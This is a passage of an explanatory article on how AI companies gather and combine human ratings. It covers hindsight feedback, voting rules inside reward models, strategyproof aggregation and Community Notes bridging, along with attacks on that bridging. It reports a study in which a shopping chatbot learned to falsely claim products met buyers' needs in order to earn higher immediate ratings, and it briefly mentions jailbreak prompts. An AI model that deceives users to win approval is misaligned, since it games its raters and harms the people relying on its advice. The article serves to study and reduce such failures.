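But paying people to rate answers doesn't by itself provide an outside view. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers rated answers from the user's position and preferred the more agreeable ones by 10.6 points overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative groups of annotators, but they haven't tested whether a model trained on those annotators' choices would be less sycophantic.

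A third party who can look up facts should judge whether the answer is right and fair to everyone involved. The user is still the better judge of whether it met their needs, so the company should keep the two judgments separate. When outside raters may share a mistake, the company can also ask them to predict what others will say and, as another check, apply the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that proves more popular than they predicted.

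### Asking after the outcome is known

Users can judge an answer more reliably once they see its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers in *RLHS*. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution but be unable to see which models have it. The chatbot can see the specifications, and it can get a good immediate rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K.

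The researchers defined the true value of the advice as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if it does

Someone who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 therefore scores 0.8.

In one experiment, models were trained on feedback from a customer simulated by a language model. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the advice's true value fell below zero. When the customer rated it after a language model had simulated the purchase and its outcome, satisfaction and true value rose together.

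This works even if the simulation isn't perfectly accurate, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims when it predicts how the product will turn out. The chatbot then can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 people, who chose products in imaginary shopping scenarios. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

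| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two models received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. For the model trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value. Later ratings clearly showed the difference between the models.

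The setting suited hindsight ratings unusually well, because each shopper had a simple requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. In real use, a tenant could wait weeks for a landlord to answer a letter, and the landlord might reject even an excellent one. A company could ask users later how things turned out, but only some would answer, which would bring back the selection bias of ordinary ratings. Hindsight ratings also miss mistakes that users never discover. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and rated the conversations well.

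### Reweighting by claim validity

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims in the training data and reweighting the data so that it doesn't favour agreement where users need correction. They haven't tested this either, and their own figures suggest it could backfire.

In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of the pairs involve valid factual claims and 10% involve invalid moral or interpersonal ones. If the margins come from Community Alignment, reweighting the two groups to count equally lowers the average preference for agreement from +3.5 to +0.9. With Arena's margins, the average rises from +15.1 to +18.8, because Arena's voters favoured agreement more strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter than when the user was right about a fact.

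Reweighting can help only if raters tend to prefer corrections to agreement when a claim is invalid. A company should measure this preference separately for each type of claim before reweighting. Where raters prefer agreement with invalid claims, it should replace their choices with judgments from informed third parties or leave those pairs of answers out of training.

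## Choosing a rule to combine raters who disagree

Honest, well-informed raters can disagree. One tenant wants a firm letter to the landlord, another wants a friendly one, and neither is mistaken. To train a single chatbot on both people's ratings, the company needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's ratings into one score or ranking. Fitting one reward model to everyone's ratings is such a rule, even if nobody at the company thinks of it that way.

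### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious case. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

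Borda(a) = average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version. When the training loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

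Suppose 100 people rank three letters: a firm one, a friendly one, and a copy of the friendly one full of typos. Sixty rank them in that order. The other 40 put the friendly letter first, the copy second, and the firm letter last.

| | Beats firm | Beats friendly | Beats friendly with typos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Friendly with typos | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

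The friendly letter gets the highest reward, although 60 people put the firm one first. If the company had never generated the copy with typos, the firm letter would have won 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must decide how to measure closeness.

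Many developers clean the data before training by replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label, which can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the rule into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The firm letter wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the training loss can also change the rule, and constructs losses that correspond to different classical voting rules.

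Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. It can also miss a good compromise, as *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) points out, because it ignores how much people like each answer. For example, all raters might value a compromise at 0.9, while two thirds value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other third value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins on Borda count although its average value is only 0.67, and the compromise comes second.

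Real reward models can depart from Borda count because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that when a model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Ge and colleagues also found a rule for such models, based on Copeland's, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) says this rule respects both unanimous and majority preferences.

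### What comparisons leave out

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, meaning benefit to the user, and 40% prefer B by 5 units. If each user's less-liked answer is worth 0, A has an average utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B has 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. B is better on average. But if each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 53%

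of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher. The formula flattens strong preferences. People who prefer an answer by 2 units choose it 88% of the time, and people who prefer one by 5 units can't choose it more than 100% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves the majority a little time, but a poorer student may lose the chance to attend college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone when there is hidden context, even with unlimited data.

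They also proved that, even with hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by average utility if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions. Random differences in mood or attention may come close to meeting this requirement, but information that only a minority needs doesn't, because its value varies much more between people. Giving strong preferences more weight can also be unwise, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

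### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in utility multiplied by η, which is larger the more reliably choices follow utilities. Dividing the utilities in the 60/40 example by 5 puts them on this scale, with η = 5. Choosing A there loses a factor of 2.0 / 1.2, or 1.67. The worst cases are more severe:

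| η | Lower limit for any rule | Upper limit for the standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The first limit is (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η), and the second is its square. The first applies when there are many possible answers and each user makes only one comparison. To see where it comes from, suppose η is 5 and a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each ordinary answer and 0 from the special one. Every answer, including the special one, then wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons, so no rule can identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08.

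*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lower limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, the mixture gives each answer a third of the time. This guarantee is for the worst case, and Nash learning would still choose A in the 60/40 example. Nash learning also needs comparisons, so it can't use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings directly. In open-ended chat, the model has to train against versions of itself.

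The standard method can do much worse when training penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues found cases where the standard method's distortion grows exponentially with η, while the limit on Nash learning's distortion stays the same. In those cases, the starting model rarely gave the answers that raters compared most. A company can avoid this mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers its current model often gives, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how well the standard method would then perform.

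More information from each rater also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal how preferences are distributed across the population. To use this information, the company must record which comparisons came from the same person and choose a rule that takes this into account. Gölz and colleagues proved that the lower limit still applies to Borda count and Nash learning, no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

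Thumbs lead to a different rule, similar to approval voting, because the yes/no classifier from the first section estimates the share of people who would press thumbs-up. Gölz and colleagues cite a result by Caragiannis and Procaccia that if the chance that someone votes for an option equals its utility to them, counting votes finds the option with the highest total utility. So if the chance of a thumbs-up rose in a straight line with utility, at the same rate for everyone, the classifier would rank answers correctly. Differences in who rates and when make this unlikely.

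A company can check how much its raters disagree before choosing a rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They used HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. The drop for the combined data revealed the conflict, even though the model had no information about which instructions each annotator had followed. They also tested the models on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. A standard reward model scored the unsafe response higher 25% of the time. This fell to 13% for a model that judged each answer by the low end of its range, and its accuracy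 on helpfulness was only two points lower.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

If raters give numerical scores, the company can combine the scores directly. Suppose five people score an answer 6, 6, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10. The mean is 5.8 and the median, the middle score, is 6. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, which gives about 6.3.

The mean is the only one of the three that takes full account of strong preferences. It would pick B in the 60/40 example if raters scored honestly on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model trained to predict scores by least squares converges to this average. But one rater may give a 9 where another would give a 7 for the same opinion, and the mean gives every rater a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth rater reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls to 5.2.

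The median stays at 6. A rater who thinks the answer deserves a 3 can't pull the median down by reporting a lower score, and reporting a score above 6 would only push it up. If all raters want the final score to be as close as possible to their own honest score, nobody gains by lying. The median also stays within the range of honest scores as long as attackers supply fewer than half of all scores. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so it picks A in the 60/40 example. It is nearly useless for thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings because it gives an answer with 51% approval the same score as one with 99%.

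The trimmed mean also doesn't change when the fifth rater reports 0, since it drops that score anyway. If one of the people who gave a 6 reports 0 as well, the trimmed mean falls to 4.3, while the median is still 6. A rater who thinks the answer deserves a 6 can get that result by falsely reporting a 5, which moves the trimmed mean from 6.3 to 6. Trimming also discards honest outliers. If a company drops the highest and lowest fifths of its thumbs ratings, and 15% of users disliked an answer because it was unsafe for people with their condition, none of their ratings count.

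### When raters have a reason to lie

A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting. The median has this property only when raters care about how close the score is to their own. Suppose the company will use the answer with the highest median, and a rival answer has 6.5. One of the people who gave the first answer a 6 wants it to win, so they report 10 instead, which raises the answer's median to 7 and makes it win.

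The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, shows that this is a general problem. If at least three answers can win and raters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is one that always follows the same rater. Borda count and a reward model that imitates it are therefore open to manipulation.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this to training with several raters who each want the chatbot to suit them. One of their examples works out as follows if the two features of an answer are brevity and warmth:

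| | Brevity | Warmth | Value to rater 1 (brevity only) | Value to rater 2 (warmth only) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest ratings, the system picks A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as rater 2 likes it, their opinions on warmth cancel out, so the system judges only on brevity and picks B. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single dishonest rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

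Making a method completely strategyproof can reduce average utility even more. They proved that any strategyproof method with k raters can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with 100 raters. This follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because a method that follows one rater's preferences may give the other 99 no utility.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It works in four steps:

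1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature of an answer.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, allowing for every set of weights within those margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

If each of k raters makes n comparisons and answers have d features, a rater can gain at most about √(d/n) by lying, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The loss in average utility is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with a similar factor on the second term. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second, so a company that doubles its raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term from growing. Paid annotators may be able to provide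 that many, but users who react to one message in a thousand will not.

The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the chatbot must be able to vary those features independently, for example by giving warmer answers without making them longer. The first term shrinks only if the median weights approach the average weights as more people take part. In the 60/40 example the median weights never approach the average, because the median rater prefers A however many raters there are. The guarantee covers only one person lying alone, so a group that agrees to lie together may still gain.

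### Protecting the worst-off group

A *max-min rule* chooses the policy whose worst-off group has the highest average utility. In the 60/40 example, that policy would serve A 71% of the time and B 29%, giving each group an average utility of 1.43.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) works this way without knowing the groups beforehand. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Training then repeatedly improves the policy for whichever group has the lowest reward.

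They first measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using raters simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. They also proved that a group's loss under a single reward model has a minimum, which grows as the group's share shrinks or its preferences become more distinctive.

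The max-min policy beat the untrained model in 60% of comparisons judged by one such minority's standards and 57.5% judged by the other group's. With a single reward model, the win rate by the minority's standards was 52% when the groups were equal in size and 45% when the minority was outnumbered ten to one. The description suggests that the max-min system trained on equal groups, so 52% is the fairer comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each figure a standard error of about 7 points. Still, max-min did better than the single model trained on equal groups for all six groups tested.

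The max-min rule favors the worst-off group even when a small gain for that group means a large loss for everyone else. It also requires the company to compare utilities between groups, but raters' comparisons reveal only differences within each group, so someone has to decide what counts as zero. People can also gain by appearing badly served. In the 60/40 example, the people who prefer B by 5 units could pretend to prefer it by only 1, by choosing it 73% of the time instead of 99%. The max-min policy would then serve B two thirds of the time, and their real utility would rise from 1.43 to 3.33. Kleine Buening and colleagues confirm that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof.

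Chatbots have some information about their users, so a company doesn't have to give everyone the same mixture of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. The method keeps one mixture of answers per group and blends the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case limit on distortion that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

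They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Its measured distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which learned a single mixture for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning did worse than chance for its worst-served group. The groups were based partly on age and gender, which a chatbot company may not know or may not want to use. The researchers also chose the groups after looking at some of the data.

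### A separate model for each user

The company could avoid combining tastes by giving each user a personal reward model. In the 60/40 example, everyone would get their favourite answer, and average utility would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, compared with 2.0 for the best single answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) defends this approach using Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't formally apply to reward models, but uses it to support the broader claim that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral.

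The main obstacle is a lack of data. At the rate Meta AI users gave hearts, someone who sends ten messages a day would give one heart about every 100 days. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that work with a handful of ratings by treating each user as a blend of a few common types. These methods still involve some aggregation, because other people's ratings define the types.

Someone who gives false ratings to a personal model mostly makes their own answers worse, which is an advantage over every shared rule. But personal models suit questions of taste rather than fact. Halpern and colleagues warn that these models can narrow the information people get and reinforce their existing beliefs. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, personal profiles made models agree inappropriately more often.

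### The "surprisingly popular" answer

On factual questions, the majority can be wrong while a minority is right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduced the "surprisingly popular" rule for such cases. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of other people will agree. The rule then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

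Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that a dripping tap entitles them to stop paying rent, and a panel votes on whether this is true. The claim is false, but 60% of people believe it, and 90% would if it were true. The panel members know roughly how common the belief would be in each case but not which case they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% of the panel will vote "true". Only 60% do, so "false" gets more votes than predicted. This makes it the surprisingly popular answer, even though most of the panel voted "true".

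Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule always finds the best answer given the evidence available to the group, if respondents reason ideally and share the same background knowledge. They also tested it on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, but the reduction was 48% on state capitals and only 14% on general knowledge. The economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT that if people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the rule picks the majority's answer.

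A thumbs-up doesn't include a prediction, so the company would have to put the second question to a panel. A panellist could also help a favoured answer by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest responses to discourage this. The rule doesn't help with questions of taste, and on factual questions it needs at least some people who know better.

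### How the rules hold up

The table compares how the rules handle four threats. "Proved" means the entry follows from a theorem or simple arithmetic under the rule's assumptions. "Measured" means an experiment, often with simulated raters, supports it, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning alone.

| Rule | Unequal participation | Exaggeration | Coordinated minority | Bias shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
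| Standard reward model | Neglects small groups (measured) | Lying can pay (proved) | A few hundred votes can change a ranking (measured) | Learns the bias (argued) |
| Mean | Favours those who rate most (proved) | One rater can move it (proved) | Moves with the group's share and scores (proved) | Shifts by the full bias (proved) |
| Median | Favours those who rate most (proved) | Safe if raters want a score near their own (proved) | Stays in the honest range below half of ratings (proved) | Shifts by the full bias (proved) |
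| Trimmed mean | Can drop small groups entirely (proved) | Limits large lies, but small ones can pay (proved) | Stays in the honest range up to the share trimmed from each end (proved) | Shifts by the full bias (proved) |
| Max-min over groups | Protects small groups it can identify (measured) | Lying can pay (proved) | A small group can gain great influence by forming its own cluster (argued) | Learns the bias (argued) |
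| Model per user | Serves people who rarely rate less well (argued) | Mostly affects the liar (argued) | Less harm, in a test on video recommendations (measured) | May get worse, since user profiles increased wrongful agreement (measured) |
| Surprisingly popular | Avoidable with a randomly chosen panel (argued) | False predictions can pay (argued) | Can distort both votes and predictions (argued) | Can correct a factual error if some raters know better (proved for ideal raters, measured for real ones) |

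## How bridging algorithms score agreement between opposed groups

Bridging scores an answer by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, instead of by its total approval. The largest system that works this way is Community Notes, where users of the social network X write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Users are rating notes rather than chatbot answers, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers have been able to study the system's strengths and failures in detail.

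Most social media feeds rank posts by expected clicks, likes and shares, so a post can do well because one group loves it, even if another group dislikes it. Bridging-based ranking, which Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe in *Bridging Systems*, puts posts that both groups like at the top. They call this signal *diverse approval*. Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, applies the idea to public debate. It groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments, then shows how much support each comment has in each group.

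The aim of bridging is mutual understanding and trust, and people can still disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn present these ideas as a research agenda. They call the benefits they describe for society speculative, and they leave open how much engagement a platform would lose.

### From a proposed note to a published one

A note is usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X's help page, the public sees the note only if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

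Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.07 million people, after leaving out rarely rated notes and inactive raters. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems. Meta built its first version on X's code, according to the company's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

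### The scoring model

X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings alone, using a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed at Twitter. The model counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
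- i_u is the leniency of rater u compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's *intercept*, meaning the approval it gets that neither lenient raters nor shared viewpoints can explain. This is the note's score.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a position on a single line. Their product is positive when both lie on the same side of zero and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

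The line's meaning comes from the ratings and isn't set in advance. In practice the line mostly separates left from right, because that disagreement best explains the ratings. The note's score leaves out the effect of this disagreement, much as style control on Chatbot Arena leaves out the effect of style.

X fits all these numbers at once by minimising

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · Σ (μ, i_u and i_n, each squared) + 0.03 · Σ (f_u and f_n, each squared)

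The last two terms are *regularization*, a penalty that keeps every estimate close to zero until there is enough data to move it. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the fit attributes as much approval as possible to shared viewpoint, and only the remainder raises i_n.

For a single note, the fit amounts to drawing a line through a set of points. Each point is one rater, with their viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating, minus μ and i_u, on the vertical axis. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n. The line is steep when only one side likes the note, and high and flat when both sides do.

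X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X refits the model every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it.

### A worked example with two camps

In this example, raters belong to two camps, with 70% at viewpoint +1 and 30% at −1. The example leaves out μ, i_u and the penalties to keep the arithmetic short.

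| | Approval in camp +1 | Approval in camp −1 | Average of all ratings | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |

Note A has the higher average rating because the larger camp likes it. In the bridging model, i_n + f_n = 0.8 for the first camp and i_n − f_n = 0.2 for the second, so A's intercept, i_n, is 0.5. Both camps give B 60%, so its intercept is 0.6 and the bridging model ranks B higher.

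When two camps are at equal distances from zero, the intercept is the average of their approval rates, regardless of each camp's size. If the first camp grew to 90% of raters, A's average rating would rise to 0.74 but its intercept would stay at 0.5. Bridging therefore removes the advantage of being the larger group, at least when the group's members rate alike.

The model doesn't require a majority in each camp, though. If everyone in the first camp and 30% of the second approved a note, it would get an intercept of 0.65 and beat B, even though most of the second camp rejected it. A max-min rule over the two camps would still choose B. The model also doesn't protect against a mistake that both camps share, since a false note with 70% approval in each would score 0.7.

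In the real fit, the number of ratings matters too. Laprevotte shows that the intercept penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note:

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u · f_n from each. If X's threshold of 0.40 applied to the example, B would need 18 ratings to reach it and A would need 36. The threshold is therefore partly a requirement for more ratings, which protects against publishing a note because a few early raters liked it but also delays good notes.

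### Evidence that bridging selects better notes

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful. Wojcik and colleagues compared that rule with the bridging model, using data from the first 45 weeks of the pilot. The data included about 160,000 ratings of 15,368 notes by about 7,500 raters.

They then showed notes to representative samples of Twitter users in a survey experiment. To measure helpfulness, they asked people for their opinion of a randomly chosen note. To test whether notes informed readers, they randomly chose who saw a note, then asked everyone whether they agreed with statements summarising the tweet's claims.

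The notes that bridging selected did better on these measures than those the 84% rule selected, and people with different political affiliations found them helpful. Their effect on readers' beliefs was similar to what large studies of professional fact-checks have found. When Twitter deployed the system, users who saw a note were significantly less likely to share the tweet.

This is good evidence that bridging finds notes that appeal broadly and change minds. It is weaker evidence that the notes are true, because a drop in agreement with a tweet is an improvement only if the tweet was wrong. The researchers also all worked for Twitter. Outside studies help address both limitations. In one that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Other studies found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

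### How dishonest raters can suppress good notes

Requiring agreement between camps makes it harder to get a bad note approved, but easier to block a good one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated raters so that they would know how helpful each note really was.

The algorithm was very accurate when 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes. It published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. But real contributors rate only a few notes each. The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X. In these simulations, even with honest raters, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

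Truong and colleagues next made some raters dishonest, so that they rated poor notes normally but marked down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Groups that coordinated to mark down only one side's helpful notes could suppress those notes with 5% to 20% of all raters.

The collapse came suddenly because X filters out people whose ratings often disagree with its final verdicts. This filter caught most dishonest raters while they made up less than about 10% of all raters. Beyond about 12%, they influenced the verdicts enough to make their own ratings look accurate.

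Five per cent of the raters in Andreou and Sirivianos's data would be more than 50,000 people. But the simulated raters were spread over all the notes. A real group could concentrate on a few, so it would need far fewer people to block any one note. Real contributors also tend to rate notes written by their political opponents, which made the simulated algorithm more accurate. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how many people it would take to disable Community Notes, but it shows that the system can fail abruptly once the filter stops working.

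### Feigned agreement between camps

An attacker can also try to get a bad note published. This takes many accounts on the same side under a simple vote, but bridging requires accounts that appear to be on opposite sides. A rater's apparent viewpoint depends entirely on their past ratings, so a group can try to build up rating histories that make its accounts look like opponents, then have them all approve the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this attack in *Gaming Consensus* and call the result *synthetic consensus*.

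The researchers, from Stanford and X, used real notes and ratings but ran everything offline. They estimated how many notes a group could lift over the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten ratings:

| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift |
|---|---|
| −0.05, where X marks a note "not helpful" | 0% |
| 0.13, the lowest quarter | 1.0% |
| 0.24, the lower half | 10.7% |
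| 0.40, the publication threshold | 31.6% |

The attack works best on mediocre notes already fairly close to the threshold, and it fails on notes that most people reject. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $30 per note, almost all of it for the accounts. The estimate doesn't account for what happens after publication, when a bad note receives honest ratings that may lower its score again.

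They also found a flaw in the scoring itself. If a note's raters all come from one side and like it, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side can raise its score. That rating pulls down the far end of the fitted line, which makes the line steeper and lifts it at viewpoint zero. Laprevotte describes the reverse case, where another "helpful" rating lowers a note's score. The model uses such ratings as evidence of the note's viewpoint, but a contributor who clicks "helpful" presumably doesn't expect to lower the note's score.

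### What X has added to the model

The published attacks mostly target the core model, and X surrounds that model with other defences. Some of them resemble the measures against fake accounts described earlier, such as requiring a verified phone number. Others check the ratings:

| Safeguard | How it works | Can it save a good note from suppression? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater filter | Ignores people whose ratings often disagree with the final verdicts | Yes, while dishonest raters are few |
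| Correlated-rater detection | Looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, and may drop their ratings | Yes, when it drops them |
| Check on heavy raters | Rescores each note without the most active 0.1% of raters, and makes low-scoring notes wait for more ratings | No |
| Minimum support | Requires at least four helpful ratings from each side | No |
| Population-sample filtering | Rescores each note using only ratings that X asked for, and blocks it if the score changes too much | No |

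X introduced population-sample filtering in response to the work on feigned agreement. Attackers need to choose which notes they rate, so X also asks a random sample of contributors to rate each note. If X asks 1% of contributors, attackers need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which raises the estimated cost to about $3,000 per note. Everyone else can still rate freely. Random sampling also reduces selection bias.

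Selvam and colleagues left out of their calculations all these safeguards and a system that predicts whether a note's status will change. They expect correlated-rater detection to be the most effective against a group that attacks many notes with the same accounts. The minimum-support rule would hardly help, because the accounts already appear to come from both sides.

Truong and colleagues included the rater filter but counted a note as published if it passed the thresholds for i_n and f_n, so their results don't reflect the later checks. Including those checks might not have made much difference, because three of the five safeguards can only hold a note back. X is therefore better protected against publishing bad notes than against having good ones suppressed.

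### One axis of disagreement or two

X's model places every rater on a single line. Two people with the same politics may differ in how much they trust health agencies, official statistics or large newspapers, and the model can't represent that difference separately.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a second axis would help. They hid some ratings, fitted the model to the rest and measured the error in predicting the hidden ones:

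| Axes of disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

Adding a second axis noticeably improves predictions, but adding a third barely helps. When the ratings were shuffled at random, a second axis no longer improved predictions, so the gain doesn't come only from giving the model more numbers to adjust. The second axis is labeled trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it.

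Calling the second dimension a trust axis is an interpretation. In another test, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and found that a second dimension still improved predictions of how those people would rate notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. A second kind of disagreement therefore persists across topics, but this dimension matched the supposed trust axis only loosely.

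Notes that divide raters on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those that were also close to neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Adding the second axis wouldn't get the notes furthest from neutral published under the current rule, because their intercepts were low in the two-axis model too. Some of them may be less helpful.

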